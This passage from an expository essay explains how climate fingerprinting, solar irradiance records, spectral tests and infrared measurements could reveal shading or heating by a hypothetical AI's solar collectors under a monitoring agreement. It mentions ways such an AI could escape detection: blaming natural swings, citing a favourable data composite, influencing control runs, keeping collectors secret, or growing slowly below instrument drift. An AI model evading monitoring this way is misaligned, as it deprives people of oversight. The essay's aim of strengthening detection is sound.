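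With both causes on the list, though, observers couldn't test the fit, because two fingerprints can reproduce almost any two measurements exactly, even if neither cause was at work. Measuring at many places and heights would make a test possible and help separate causes with similar patterns. If the second possible cause had the pattern (−1, −0.4) instead of (−1, +1), the interval for shade would be ten times as wide. If greenhouse gases had the pattern (+1, −1), equal amounts of greenhouse gas and particles would cancel at both heights, and observers would see no change. In practice, observers could tell the two apart by other differences, such as how their effects vary with latitude and season.

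### How much of the Earth's warming came from outside

Researchers have tested the method most thoroughly on recent global warming. The hardest question has been how much of the warming could have come from slow natural swings in the oceans. The size of these swings differs widely between climate models. In control runs, the standard deviation of 40-year temperature trends varies by up to a factor of ten from model to model. The observed warming of 0.76 °C between 1980 and 2019 was five or more standard deviations in the less variable models, but only about two in some of the most variable ones.

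Sippel, Meinshausen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust detection of forced warming*, looked for a fingerprint that would depend less on which climate model was right. They trained a statistical model to estimate forced warming from temperature maps, and penalised it when its errors rose and fell with the slow natural swings. The resulting fingerprint gave negative weights to parts of the North Atlantic, the eastern Pacific and the Southern Ocean, where the swings are strong. When a swing warms these areas along with the rest of the globe, the negative weights partly cancel its effect on the estimate.

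They then calculated, with more than 95 per cent confidence, the smallest share of the warming that natural swings could not explain. This share was at least 85 per cent for a model with typical variability and 56 per cent for the most variable model, whereas the global mean temperature alone gave as little as 10 per cent. When they doubled the variability in all the control runs, the share for the typical model fell to about 70 per cent, but they could still detect forced warming with the most variable model. Detection would have failed only if they had multiplied the typical model's variability by more than six.

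A minimum share of this kind would suit an agreement with an AI, because it limits how much of a change the AI could blame on the climate's natural swings. But it doesn't identify the outside cause. The 85 per cent includes any effect of the Sun and volcanoes, and Sippel and colleagues relied on other evidence to conclude that human activity was the main influence. The fingerprint could also be unreliable if all the models get the patterns of natural variability wrong, although the researchers saw no sign of a fundamental error of that kind.

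Li, Wang and their colleagues separated the human influences from one another. They applied a newer method, whose intervals better reflect the uncertainty in C, to temperatures from 1951 to 2020. They calculated the warming from each cause by multiplying the change the models predicted for it by its estimated scaling factor. They found that human activity had made the globe between 1.01 and 1.25 °C warmer in 2010–2020 than in the late nineteenth century. The observed warming was 1.21 °C.

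| Cause | Contribution to global temperature, 2010–2020 against 1850–1900 (90% interval) |
|---|---|
| Greenhouse gases | +1.70 to +2.11 °C |
| Fine particles from human activity | −0.89 to −0.42 °C |
| Natural forcings | −0.03 to +0.08 °C |

So human particle pollution had cancelled roughly a quarter to a half of the warming from greenhouse gases, and the researchers could still estimate both. This is encouraging for an agreement, because shade created by an AI might cancel human warming in the same way. But the upper end of the interval for the particles is twice the lower end, so observers might be able to prove that shade exists long before they could say how much there was.

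This analysis did not detect natural forcings. When the team applied an older method to the same data, it got narrower intervals, which suggested that natural forcings were detectable. A method that understates uncertainty can therefore identify a cause without enough evidence.

Regional results were less reliable. In four regions, including the Russian Arctic and the Tibetan Plateau, the models predicted significantly more human-caused change than observers measured. The team found no clear human effect in New Zealand, and they could not separately detect any of the three causes in the South American monsoon region. Natural variability is larger over a small area, and models reproduce local climate less well. If an AI's waste heat affected only one region, observers would need either a larger effect or better local models before they could accuse the AI.

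### How soon a known pattern emerges

Researchers can often identify a cause much earlier by looking where natural variability is small and has a different pattern from the change the cause would produce. The change may be larger or more harmful elsewhere.

*Exceptional stratospheric contribution to human fingerprints on atmospheric temperature* recounts a 1967 prediction that carbon dioxide would warm the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, and cool the stratosphere above it. Satellites have since measured this pattern. A recent US Department of Energy report disputed it, but Santer, Solomon and colleagues (2026) reject that claim in *Modeled and Observed Stratospheric Temperature Changes* and conclude that the pattern is identifiable with high confidence.

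The same scientists had already studied how early people could have detected human influence on the climate. In *Human influence on climate detectable in the late 19th century*, Santer, Solomon and colleagues (2025) imagined that accurate measurements of atmospheric temperature had begun in 1860, and used modern climate models to simulate those measurements. Scientists could have identified human-caused cooling in the middle and upper stratosphere by about 1885, or by 1894 with good measurements only from northern mid-latitudes. Carbon dioxide rose by just 10 ppm between 1860 and 1899, according to the broadcaster KEYT. Warming of the troposphere became identifiable only in the second half of the twentieth century, partly because human and natural changes look more alike there, according to Scientific American's *A Thought Experiment Reveals the Fingerprints of Climate Change Came Early*.

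Guan, Santer and colleagues found something similar for ozone in *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s* (2026). They ran one model 16 times with slightly different starting conditions to separate the shared trend from the random differences between runs. If monitoring had begun in 1950, ozone loss in the tropical upper stratosphere would have been detectable in 1957, nearly 30 years before scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole. The tropical loss was fairly small, but it stood out because natural variability was even smaller. Carbon tetrachloride, an industrial solvent, caused most of the early loss.

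Ozone loss could not have been detected that early from the total amount of ozone above the ground. Between 1950 and 1960, the total's natural variability was at least twice as large as the loss at every latitude, because changes at different heights masked one another. Greenhouse gases also delayed detection by slightly increasing ozone in the middle and upper stratosphere. Under an agreement that relied on totals and global averages, damage could go unnoticed for years even with excellent instruments.

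To find when a pattern emerges, Guan and colleagues measured how closely the simulated trends matched the expected fingerprint, and how closely natural variability matched it by chance. They divided the first number by the second and looked for the year when the ratio passed the 95 per cent confidence threshold and stayed above it. The ratio tends to rise over time because a steady trend accumulates while random variations average out.

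In the earlier example of a region that warms by 0.01 °C a year, a pattern that stood out ten times as clearly, like the one in Sippel's lecture, would cut the wait from about 23 years to about 5.

These historical results are optimistic in one respect, because the researchers knew which pattern to look for. A scientist with a modern satellite in 1885 would have had no climate model to explain why the stratosphere was cooling. Observers of an AI would know only the patterns of activities they had thought of, and they would need other methods for a change that nobody had predicted.

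The choice of statistical method can also greatly affect how long detection takes. *Detecting sulphate aerosol geoengineering with different methods* (Lo, Charlton-Perez and colleagues, 2016) studied how long it would take to detect a deliberate release of 5 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year into the stratosphere. It compared simulations from five climate models, using only the global mean temperature near the surface. With the usual fingerprinting method and no filtering, 64 per cent of the comparisons needed 25 years or more. When the data were first filtered to bring out trends, 66 per cent needed fewer than 10 years. With the same filter and a method that did not assume a constant background, 80 per cent needed fewer than 10 years.

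This is probably the closest existing study to the problem of an AI that releases particles, and it shows how the two sides could disagree. The AI could defend itself with the slow method while humans accused it with the fast one, so they should choose a method before anyone sees the data. They should also include stratospheric temperatures in the analysis. These would probably reveal such a release sooner, because the particles would warm the stratosphere while greenhouse gases cooled it.

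### The dispute over the statistics

Allen and Tett warned in their 1999 paper, which became the standard account of optimal fingerprinting, that the method can produce false detections. Climate models tend to show too little variability over small areas. Optimal fingerprinting favours patterns with little natural variability, so it may favour those whose variability the model has underestimated. The residual consistency test was meant to guard against this.

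The economist Ross McKitrick thinks the method has more fundamental problems. McKitrick (2022) recalls his paper from the year before, which argued that there was no sound basis for believing that the method gives unbiased and significant results. One of his main objections is that the scaling factors are unbiased only if whatever the equation leaves out is unrelated to the fingerprints. If researchers omit a real cause whose pattern overlaps with a listed one, the equation attributes some of the omitted cause's effect to the listed one, as happened when the observers in the example forgot about shade. He also objects that nobody had stated precisely what the residual consistency test was testing, so a model could pass it and still be wrong. Finally, he points out that the control runs come from models that already assume greenhouse gases have a strong effect, so they cannot represent a world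 in which that assumption is false.

*A Review on the Optimal Fingerprinting Approach in Climate Change Studies* (2022) replies that the method survives much of this criticism if the control runs are independent of the observations and give an estimate of C that approaches the real variability as the number of runs grows. But modellers might adjust a model to match the same temperature record they later use to test it, and a model with unrealistic variability will give the wrong C however many times they run it.

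A wrong C affects the intervals more than it affects the scaling factors. If natural variability averages out to zero and is unrelated to the fingerprints, any fixed set of weights gives the right factors on average. Suppose the true standard deviation of the errors in the shade example were 0.3 instead of 0.1. The factor for shade would still be 0.54, but its interval would widen to ± 0.64 and include 0, so the observers could no longer claim a detection.

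McKitrick was right that the method's guarantees depend on conditions that researchers had not always checked, and later statistical work confirmed that many published intervals were too narrow. But the central finding about global warming has held up well. Li, Wang and their colleagues still detected human influence with their improved intervals, and Sippel's team detected outside forcing even after doubling the natural variability. The criticism would matter more for an agreement with an AI, because observers would be looking for small effects, and a modest error in C could change whether they detected one. They would also need to build and run their own climate models, since an AI that supplied the control runs could influence C.

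### Causes that interact and variability that changes

The fingerprint equation assumes that effects add up, so that shade and greenhouse gases together do what each would do alone. Lucarini and Chekroun (2024), in *Detecting and Attributing Change in Climate and Complex Systems*, gave this assumption a firmer basis. They derived the equation from linear response theory, a branch of physics that predicts how a system reacts to small disturbances. In their derivation, the fingerprint of a cause at time t is

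x(t) = κ ∫ G(t − s) g(s) ds

where κ is the strength of the forcing, g(s) is how it varied over time, and G describes how the climate responds in the years after a brief push. The integral adds up the lingering effects of every past push. G is zero before the push, so the effect always follows the cause.

The theory implies that each scaling factor would equal 1, apart from random error, if researchers had a perfect model and included every forcing. A factor clearly different from 1 therefore points to a fault in the model, a wrong estimate of the forcing, a missing cause, or effects that interact rather than simply add up. *Theoretical tools for understanding the climate crisis from Hasselmann's program and beyond* (2023) describes factors above or below 1 as a very simplified substitute for such interactions.

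Lucarini and Chekroun tested their approach on two simulated climates. In a simple model of temperature at 37 latitudes, carbon dioxide rose for a century while particles, which peaked after about 50 years, cooled part of the Northern Hemisphere. Across 100 runs, they could attribute changes to both causes between years 30 and 50. As the particles declined, their effect could no longer be distinguished from natural variability, while the effect of carbon dioxide became clearer. In a more realistic model with 2,048 grid points, they could attribute the warming to carbon dioxide after the second decade. The scaling factors centred on 1 in both tests, as the theory predicts, but each test took its fingerprints and its supposed observations from the same model, and nobody will have a model that good of the real Earth.

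The derivation gives the equation the physical foundation that critics said it lacked. It does not solve the problem of estimating C from too few control runs, and it applies only to disturbances small enough for the climate to respond roughly in proportion. For stronger ones, Lucarini and Chekroun propose extra fingerprints for the ways causes interact. The calculation is still an ordinary regression, but three causes would require as many as nine extra fingerprints, each needing more simulations. Near a tipping point, where a small push can cause a large and lasting change, the estimates may become very uncertain or biased. Lucarini and Chekroun also warn against the common practice of combining fingerprints from different models, because each model has its own pattern of natural variability.

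Most applications also assume that natural variability stays the same over the period. Li, Wang and their colleagues state this assumption and see no evidence that the variance has changed at the scales they study. But *Theoretical tools for understanding the climate crisis from Hasselmann's program and beyond* notes that the classical method cannot account for such a change. This would matter if collectors passed in front of the Sun irregularly, making the weather more erratic without changing the average much. A test that looked only for a shift in the average could then miss the harm, so observers would need a separate check on how much the weather varies from year to year.

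### Evidence that does not depend on a climate model

All these fingerprints come from simulations. *Granger causal inference for climate change attribution* (Risser, Ombadi and Wehner, 2024) compares this approach with one that relies mainly on observations. The observational approach uses the economist Clive Granger's definition, under which a cause must come before its effect and help predict it.

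Observers of an AI could try to predict each year's temperature from earlier temperatures, volcanic eruptions and greenhouse gases. They would then add the area of the AI's collectors in earlier years and see whether the predictions improved by more than chance would explain. This test would be quick and would not depend on a climate model having the right variability. Risser and colleagues recommend using it alongside simulations, because people can be more confident in a conclusion that both support.

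But better prediction is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, even a simulated one. If particle pollution from human industry grew in the same years as the collectors, and the observers left it out of their analysis, they could blame the collectors for cooling that humans had caused. Yearly data would also miss any effect that appeared and vanished within a year. The observers would need to know how large the collectors were, so this approach would help little if the AI kept the collectors secret.

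## Telling a dimmer Sun from a shaded one

Climate fingerprints can help distinguish shade from volcanic dust or greenhouse gases, but they would hardly distinguish it from a fainter Sun, because both reduce the sunlight reaching the Earth and the climate responds in much the same way. Observers would have to study the sunlight itself to tell the two apart.

The main quantity to measure is total solar irradiance, the Sun's power per square metre above the atmosphere, which averages about 1,361 watts. Scientists adjust every reading to the Earth's mean distance from the Sun, because the Earth's slightly oval orbit would otherwise make the readings vary by almost 7 per cent each year, far more than any change discussed below.

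### How much the Sun varies by itself

Kopp (2016), in *Magnitudes and timescales of total solar irradiance variability*, brings together what is known about the Sun's natural changes.

| Timescale | Change in total irradiance | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | About 0.01% | Churning gas and oscillations at the surface |
| Days to weeks | About 0.1%, and once 0.34% | Sunspots and faculae |
| 11-year solar cycle | About 0.1% | Faculae outweighing sunspots |
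| Centuries | Uncertain, probably below 0.1% | Slow changes in magnetic activity |
| A million years | About 0.009% brighter | Ageing of the Sun |

Sunspots are dark patches where strong magnetic fields hold back the hot gas rising from below. Faculae are bright magnetic patches that often surround them. Large sunspot groups cut the sunlight by 0.34 per cent in October 2003, the largest short-term drop that instruments had recorded when Kopp wrote. Over a whole solar cycle, the faculae add more light than the spots remove, so the Sun is brightest when it has the most spots.

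Observers therefore can't recognise shade from the size of a dimming alone. A loss of 0.1 per cent would be ordinary if it lasted a week or developed over the second half of a solar cycle, but very unusual if it persisted through two cycles.

### Planets as test shades

Venus and Mercury sometimes pass directly between the Earth and the Sun. Astronomers know the size and path of each planet, so they can calculate the dimming in advance and check whether their instruments detect it.

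Kopp reports that SORCE/TIM, a NASA instrument orbiting the Earth, observed two transits of Venus and two of Mercury. Venus blocked about 0.1 per cent of the sunlight and was unmistakable. Mercury blocked about 0.004 per cent. The instrument could detect changes smaller than 0.001 per cent, but the Sun's own flicker of 0.01 per cent largely hid the drop caused by Mercury. Averaging the readings before, during and after Mercury's 2016 transit gave a drop of 0.004 per cent, with an uncertainty about as large as the drop.

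In a photograph of the Sun, though, Mercury is an obvious black dot. Observers with a telescope would find a single object of that size long before they noticed a drop in the Sun's total light. They could not find small collectors this way. From the Earth, a collector 1 kilometre wide at Mercury's distance from the Sun would span about 0.002 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), less than a tenth of what the largest solar telescope can resolve.

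A weak dip in sunlight is easier to detect if it repeats. The Kepler space telescope, which searched for planets around other stars, relied on at least three transits, or passes of a planet in front of its star, for each discovery. If an AI bunched its collectors in one part of an orbit at Mercury's distance, the bunch would pass in front of the Sun about every 116 days as seen from the Earth, whereas sunspots come back into view about every 27 days as the Sun rotates. Averaging the readings from 25 passes, which would take about eight years, would reduce random noise to a fifth of its level in a single pass. But collectors spread evenly along their orbits would cause a steady loss of light instead of separate dips, and observers would need a record that remains reliable for decades to detect it.

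### Building one record from many instruments

*Solar irradiance measurements* (Kopp, 2025) describes how the instruments work. Sunlight enters a black cavity through an opening of known area, while an electric heater keeps the cavity at a constant temperature. The heater needs less power when the Sun is also warming the cavity, and this drop in heater power, divided by the area of the opening, gives the irradiance. Ultraviolet light slowly damages the black coating, so most instruments have spare cavities that are rarely exposed to the Sun. Operators compare the spare cavities with the main one to estimate the damage and correct for it.

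Nearly 20 missions have contributed to an unbroken record since 1978. Several teams have used the overlaps between instruments to join the measurements into a single series, called a composite. The composites agree well on changes over days and years, but not on slow trends.

Much of the disagreement comes from a gap between the measurements of two NASA instruments, ACRIM-1 and ACRIM-2, after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 delayed the launch of the second. Two other instruments measured the Sun during the gap. One, on the Nimbus-7 satellite, had no spare sensor cavity to reveal damage to the main one. The other measured the Sun for only three minutes every two weeks, and its readings were noisy. The estimated trend across the gap depends on which instrument scientists use and how they correct its readings.

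*Long-term changes in solar activity and irradiance* (Chatzistergos, Krivova and Yeo, 2023) compares the composites at successive solar minima, the quiet periods between cycles. The table gives some of its results, converted here to ppm a year. PMOD is named after a Swiss observatory and ACRIM after the NASA instruments. The other two composites use newer statistical methods.

| Composite | 1986–1996 | 1996–2009 | 1986–2009 |
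|---|---|---|---|
| ACRIM | +35 | −18 | +5.6 |
| PMOD | −1.2 | −7.3 | −4.8 |
| Dudok de Wit and colleagues | +13 | −9.2 | +0.7 |
| Montillet and colleagues | +0.7 | −12 | −6.2 |

According to Kopp's 2016 review, the rise in the ACRIM composite led to a claim, quickly discredited by other scientists, that the Sun had caused as much as 69 per cent of the past century's warming. The rise probably comes from an instrument error. Chatzistergos and colleagues report that it matches a sudden change in the sensitivity of the Nimbus-7 instrument in 1989, and that measurements of the Sun's magnetic field show no corresponding increase. *Revisiting the SATIRE-S irradiance reconstruction* (2025) also traces the rise to uncorrected problems in the Nimbus-7 data.

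The composite by Dudok de Wit and colleagues was the first to include uncertainties, which are about 0.1 watts per square metre after 2000 but about 0.5, or 370 ppm, near the start of the record. The uncertainty is also greater for changes over decades than over days, because small instrument errors build up. This is the record's most important weakness for an agreement meant to last centuries.

Agreement between instruments doesn't prove that they are right, either. By the early 2000s, four instruments agreed on an irradiance near 1,366 watts per square metre. SORCE/TIM then measured about 1,361. Its small measuring opening was at the front. In earlier instruments, that opening sat behind a wider one that let in two to three times as much light as needed, and some of the excess scattered into the measuring cavity. Laboratory tests later confirmed that the older instruments read too high.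 Their teams had typically claimed an accuracy of about 0.1 per cent, but the real error was closer to 0.4 per cent.

Scientists are still revising the record. Kopp (2026) announced new versions of the data from SORCE/TIM and its two successors in *Updates (Including Two ‘Final’ Final Updates) to Total Irradiance Monitor Data*, and these versions are now going into updated composites. Coddington, Harber and colleagues (2025) produced another composite in *Analysis of the Long-Term Stability of TSI Instruments Using Allan Deviation*. Allan deviation measures how much an instrument's readings vary over different lengths of time. Chatzistergos (2026) reports in *Secular Trends in Solar Irradiance* that the available composites still imply conflicting long-term trends.

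Humans who allege shading could cite a series that shows a decline, and the AI could cite ACRIM in response. The two sides would therefore need to agree on a composite in advance, as they would on a statistical method. They should also keep the raw readings so that anyone can repeat the analysis.

### What older evidence can add

Fewer than five solar cycles have passed since 1978, so scientists use indirect evidence to study slower changes. Tree rings contain carbon-14 and ice cores contain beryllium-10, radioactive atoms that form when cosmic rays strike the atmosphere. The Sun's magnetic field deflects more of these rays when the Sun is active, so fewer of the atoms form. Scientists must allow for volcanic eruptions and for changes in the climate and the Earth's magnetic field.

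Most reconstructions suggest that the Sun has brightened by less than 1 watt per square metre since the Maunder Minimum, a period of few sunspots between 1645 and 1715. Two models gave much larger increases between the solar minima of 1700 and 1986, 3.5 to 5.5 watts in the first and about 2.2 in the second. *Re-evaluating solar irradiance reconstructions* (Chatzistergos, Krivova and colleagues, 2026) updated both models and checked them against satellite measurements. The increases fell to between 0.1 and 0.44 watts in the first and about 0.22 in the second.

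The trouble, as with the ACRIM gap, came mainly from joining two records. Carbon-14 is much less reliable after about 1880, because fossil fuels and later nuclear tests changed the carbon in the air. Direct counts of cosmic-ray particles began only in 1951. The models had linked the two records badly and smoothed them in a way that required a guess about future solar activity. The new link uses ground-based magnetic measurements that go back to 1845.

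The largest of the revised estimates averages only about 1 ppm a year over the 286 years, although the Sun may have changed faster for shorter periods. These atoms would be useful under an agreement because they respond to the Sun's magnetism, not its light. Shade would not affect them, so they could show how the Sun itself had changed. Estimates based on them are too imprecise to settle a dispute about the past few decades.

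Computer simulations give a different kind of limit, which is how faint the Sun would become if the process that generates its large-scale magnetic field stopped completely. The review by Chatzistergos, Krivova and Yeo puts this at 2 watts per square metre below the 2019 minimum, with an uncertainty of 0.7. If irradiance fell well below that, by 4 watts for example, and stayed there, a change in solar magnetism could not explain it. Observers would first suspect a fault in their instruments, and then shading.

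Astronomers also study stars like the Sun, because observing many stars for a few years can reveal what one star might do over millennia. In 2012 Judge and colleagues used solar and stellar data to argue that the Sun may have been 3 watts per square metre fainter during the Maunder Minimum, and in 2016 Kopp thought this possible. Timo Reinhold and colleagues reported in 2020 that several hundred stars with temperatures and rotation periods close to the Sun's typically varied about five times as much as the Sun does. But a star's rotation is easier to measure if it has large spots, so their sample may have favoured active stars. The comparison is a reason not to assume the Sun will always be as steady as it has been since 1978, but it can't establish whether any particular dimming was natural.

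### A shade that grows by 5 ppm a year

Suppose an AI's collectors block 5 ppm more of the Earth's sunlight each year. In his 2025 review, Kopp writes that instruments for detecting slow changes in the Sun should drift by less than 10 ppm a year and have an absolute accuracy (how close a reading is to the true value) better than 100 ppm. The early instruments did not meet the drift requirement, while the newest ones come close to meeting both.

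A drift of 10 ppm a year could hide the shade for as long as the drift continued. After 20 years, the shade would have reached 100 ppm, but the drift could have reached 200. Even recent instruments drift apart at similar rates. *Assessment of Instrument Performance of the FY3E/JTSIM/DARA Radiometer* (2025) compares a Swiss instrument on a Chinese satellite with an older one on the European SOHO spacecraft and finds that their readings diverged by about 6 ppm a year. The paper calls this marginal, which is fair for most purposes, but it is faster than the shade grows in this example, which is 5 ppm a year.

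Absolute measurements are more useful in the long run because their error does not grow each year. The shade would equal 100 ppm after 20 years, but detecting it would take longer because both the first and the last measurement could be wrong. If each has an independent standard error of 100 ppm, the error in their difference is 100 × √2, or about 141 ppm. The shade would reach twice that after 57 years. Taking several measurements at each end would shorten the wait only if their errors were independent, unlike those of the instruments that agreed on 1,366 watts, which all shared the same fault.

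A shade of 100 ppm would have very little effect on the climate. It would remove about 0.136 watts from each square metre facing the Sun. The Earth's surface has four times the area of the disc that intercepts sunlight, and the Earth reflects about 29 per cent of what arrives, so the forcing is

0.136 ÷ 4 × 0.71 ≈ 0.024 watts per square metre.

That is less than a hundredth of the forcing from the waste heat in Drescher's example, which warmed the planet by 0.7 °C. Observers would mainly gain an early warning. If the shade started at 5 ppm and doubled every year, it would pass 100 ppm in the fifth year and 1 per cent in the eleventh. A loss of 1 per cent would be impossible to miss, because it is about ten times the change over a solar cycle.

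The Sun's own changes make the test harder. Observers can reduce the effect of the 11-year cycle by comparing solar minima, but the minima also differ. Between 1986 and 2009, irradiance fell by 4.8 ppm a year in the PMOD composite and by 6.2 ppm a year in the one by Montillet and colleagues, similar to the effect of the shade in this example. Observers attribute the fall to the Sun because its magnetic field at quiet times weakened over the same period. If collectors had also been in orbit, observers would have needed a way to work out how much of the loss each caused.

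### How much light collectors would block

Drescher estimates that an empty ring at Mercury's distance, left open to let sunlight reach the Earth, would take up only 0.004 per cent of the sphere around the Sun. That calculation treats the Sun as a point. The ring would be about 4,900 kilometres wide, but the Sun is about 1.39 million kilometres across, so people on the Earth would see a thin bright line across a dark disc and receive less than 1 per cent of their usual sunlight.

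To keep the whole disc visible, the gap must include every straight line from the Earth to any part of the Sun's face. At Mercury's mean distance from the Sun, which is 0.387 times the Earth's, the bundle of lines is 1 − 0.387 = 0.613 times as wide as the Sun, or about 853,000 kilometres. Allowing for the Earth's width as well, the gap would span about 0.85 degrees as seen from the Sun. A ring this wide takes up about 0.7 per cent of the sphere.

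To spare the sunlight that the Earth receives, the AI would therefore have to let about 16 million times as much pass through the ring. It could recover most of that with more collectors further out, or it could leave only a moving hole in front of the Earth, which would take up about 14 ppm of the sphere at any moment.

Any freely orbiting collector moves in a plane that passes through the Sun, so it must cross the plane of the Earth's orbit twice on every circuit, and a swarm of them could not leave that plane permanently empty. To avoid shading the Earth, the AI would have to time each crossing so that the collector was not in front of the Earth, turn it edge-on as it passed, or hold it in place with the pressure of sunlight on a very thin sail. Errors in any of these would cause some shade, so a little shade could be evidence of poor maintenance rather than a decision to take the Earth's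 light.

A single collector would be undetectable in the Sun's total light. At Mercury's distance, a collector of 1 square kilometre would hide about 1.75 parts in a trillion of the Sun's disc, so blocking 100 ppm would take 57 million of them in front of the disc at once. If the AI spread them evenly over the whole sphere, it would need about 4.2 trillion square kilometres of collectors. They would catch 0.01 per cent of the Sun's output, around two billion times the power humanity now uses. An AI could therefore build an enormous industry before its shade was large enough to measure.

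### Testing whether the Sun itself has changed

Because sunspots and faculae cause almost all of the Sun's known variation over days to decades, scientists can estimate its brightness without measuring its total light. They use images and magnetic maps to find how much of the disc each kind of region covers. In a simple model,

F = Fq + s(Fs − Fq) + f(Ff − Fq)

where F is the irradiance, and Fq, Fs and Ff are what it would be if the whole disc were quiet, covered in spots or covered in faculae. The shares of the disc that spots and faculae actually cover are s and f.

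Suppose, with invented numbers, that spots cover 0.3 per cent of the disc and are 30 per cent fainter than the quiet surface, while faculae cover 3 per cent and are 4 per cent brighter. The spots remove 0.09 per cent of the light and the faculae add 0.12 per cent, so the Sun should be 0.03 per cent brighter than when it is quiet. If an instrument measures it as 0.02 per cent fainter, 0.05 per cent of the expected light is missing. The cause could be shade, a faulty instrument or a change that the model leaves out.

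This test works because scientists infer the magnetic field from its effect on narrow lines in the Sun's spectrum. A collector that blocks all colours equally makes the lines fainter but does not change their shape. The best models also match measurements very well over short periods. SATIRE, for example, reproduced 97 per cent of the variability that SORCE/TIM measured between February 2003 and October 2009, and 92 per cent of the variability in the PMOD composite from 1978 to 2013. Kopp attributes the poorer match to PMOD partly to less stable instruments and partly to older magnetic maps of lower quality.

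The main weakness is that models and measurements aren't fully independent. Scientists adjust the models to fit measured irradiance, and they sometimes use solar activity to judge which instrument has drifted. Both practices are sensible only if nothing but the Sun can change the sunlight. Once an AI has collectors in space, a scientist who saw irradiance fall below the model's prediction might assume that the instrument had degraded and correct the readings upwards, which would remove the evidence of shade. Observers should fit the models only to data from before the AI's activity began, and keep any later corrections based on solar activity out of the record they use to judge the AI.

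A second test is to measure the Sun's brightness from far away from the Earth. A dimmer Sun would look dimmer from every direction, after averaging over a few solar rotations to remove the effect of sunspots, whereas shade might fall mainly on the Earth. The present instruments are badly placed for this comparison because most orbit close to the Earth and SOHO's is about 1.5 million kilometres away, almost on the line from the Earth to the Sun, so they would all be in nearly the same shade. An instrument 60 degrees behind the Earth in its orbit would have a separate view. To compare it with the others at the level of 100 ppm, its operators should first run it beside them near the Earth and then send it away.

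Other planets could provide a rougher check without a new spacecraft. They shine by reflected sunlight, so they would fade if something shaded them or if the Sun dimmed. If a nearly complete swarm left a gap only 0.85 degrees wide for the Earth, people would still have normal daylight, but Jupiter would usually be outside the gap, because its orbit is tilted by about 1.3 degrees to the Earth's, and it would almost disappear from the night sky. This check would not detect small amounts of shade, because clouds and haze on the planets change their brightness by much more than 100 ppm. If a thin swarm covered every direction equally, neither planets nor distant instruments would reveal any difference.

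### What colour can reveal

The Sun's ultraviolet light varies much more than its visible light, whereas solid collectors would dim both by the same fraction. Over three solar cycles, instruments measured changes of about 8 to 10 per cent at 200 to 205 nanometres, while total irradiance changed by only about 0.1 per cent. If total irradiance fell by 0.05 per cent, ultraviolet light near 200 nanometres should therefore fall by roughly 4 or 5 per cent if the cause was declining solar activity, but by only 0.05 per cent if it was shade.

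This contrast would make a rapid change fairly easy to classify, but ultraviolet instruments degrade much faster than those that measure total irradiance. One needed corrections of about 20 per cent at wavelengths between 190 and 210 nanometres. For slow changes, observers could use the magnesium index, which compares the centre of a spectral line near 280 nanometres with the light on either side of it. Faculae change this ratio, but shade that dims both parts equally does not, and most instrument damage also cancels out. If the index stayed constant while total irradiance fell, observers would have reason to suspect something other than the Sun's magnetic activity. However, the index is only a guide to faculae, and small differences between instruments can disturb it over decades.

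Astronomers have already used colour to investigate a suspected megastructure. Between 2009 and 2013, the Kepler telescope recorded irregular dips of up to 22 per cent in the brightness of Boyajian's star. A planet would have caused regular and much shallower dips. Some astronomers suggested a swarm of comets, and others raised the possibility of alien structures.

In 2017 the star began to dim again, by 1 to 2.5 per cent, and astronomers observed it in several colours. Boyajian and colleagues reported the following year that the dips were deeper in blue light than in red. Solid objects would have blocked both colours equally. Dust grains much smaller than a thousandth of a millimetre scatter blue light more strongly, so ordinary dust fitted the observations well. But the team could not rule out changes in the star's own surface, because a cooling surface also loses more blue light than red.

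Colour would be even less conclusive for observers of an AI. Larger dust grains block all colours almost equally and could be mistaken for collectors. Fine dust might come from a comet, or from an AI taking apart Mercury. A shade that dimmed the Sun by 100 ppm would also be at most a hundredth as deep as the dips of Boyajian's star. If its depth differed by a tenth between blue and red light, observers would have to detect a difference of 10 ppm, and present instruments that measure colours separately are not stable enough to do that over decades.

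### The heat that collectors give off

The infrared from collectors can outweigh the cooling effect of their shade. If the swarm that covers 100 ppm of the sphere at Mercury's distance shades all directions equally, stores no energy and radiates evenly, it returns as much power to the Earth in infrared as it removes in sunlight. The Earth would still warm slightly, because it reflects 29 per cent of sunlight but absorbs nearly all of the infrared. The lost sunlight gives a forcing of −0.024 watts per square metre and the infrared adds about 0.034, leaving a net forcing of +0.01. Observers who measured less sunlight and expected the Earth to cool would be wrong.

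Collectors beyond the Earth's orbit would not shade the Earth, but they could still warm it. In *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (2025), Ian Marius Peters considers surrounding the Sun with solar cells. He concludes that a complete sphere would make the Earth too hot to live on. A partial one at 2.13 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, capturing about 4 per cent of the Sun's output, would warm the Earth by less than 3 °C.

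A rough calculation gives a similar result for the partial sphere. At that distance each square metre of collector receives about 300 watts, and if it radiates equally from both sides, it sends 150 watts inwards. With 4 per cent of the sphere covered, the Earth's surface receives an average of 0.04 × 150 = 6 watts of infrared per square metre, or 2.5 per cent of the roughly 240 watts of sunlight it absorbs. Temperature rises with the fourth root of the absorbed power, so the Earth would warm by about 0.6 per cent of its absolute temperature, or 1.8 °C, before feedbacks.

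The usual solar instruments would miss nearly all of this heat because they accept light only from a narrow area around the Sun. A swarm at Mercury's distance would extend up to 23 degrees from the Sun, and a sphere beyond the Earth's orbit would fill the whole sky. A record of total solar irradiance could therefore look normal while collectors were warming the planet.

Infrared might also reveal collectors while their shade was still far too small to measure, provided the AI did not direct their heat away from the Earth. Very little heat naturally reaches the Earth from anywhere in the sky except the Sun. Kopp's 2025 review lists about 0.01 watts per square metre of infrared from the full Moon and less than a hundred-thousandth of a watt from all the stars together. A swarm covering 100 ppm would add 0.034 watts, more than three times the Moon's contribution. Infrared telescopes normally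 avoid pointing within 23 degrees of the Sun, so observers would need one designed to look closer.

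## Investigating a change that nobody predicted

The tests described so far work only if someone has already thought of the cause. If the AI did something no human had imagined, observers would have only an unexpected reading and would have to work backwards from it to the cause.

Atmospheric scientists have investigated two changes that nobody predicted in recent years. They traced much of a rise in emissions of a banned gas to eastern China, but still disagree about why 2023 was so hot.

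### Subtracting the known causes

Investigators start with the observed change, subtract the effect of every known influence, and study what is left, which statisticians call the residual. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year is 0.5 °C warmer than the baseline. Human emissions account for 0.2 °C of this. El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific that returns every few years, accounts for 0.1 °C. Particles from a volcano cooled the year by 0.05 °C. The residual is 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.25 °C.

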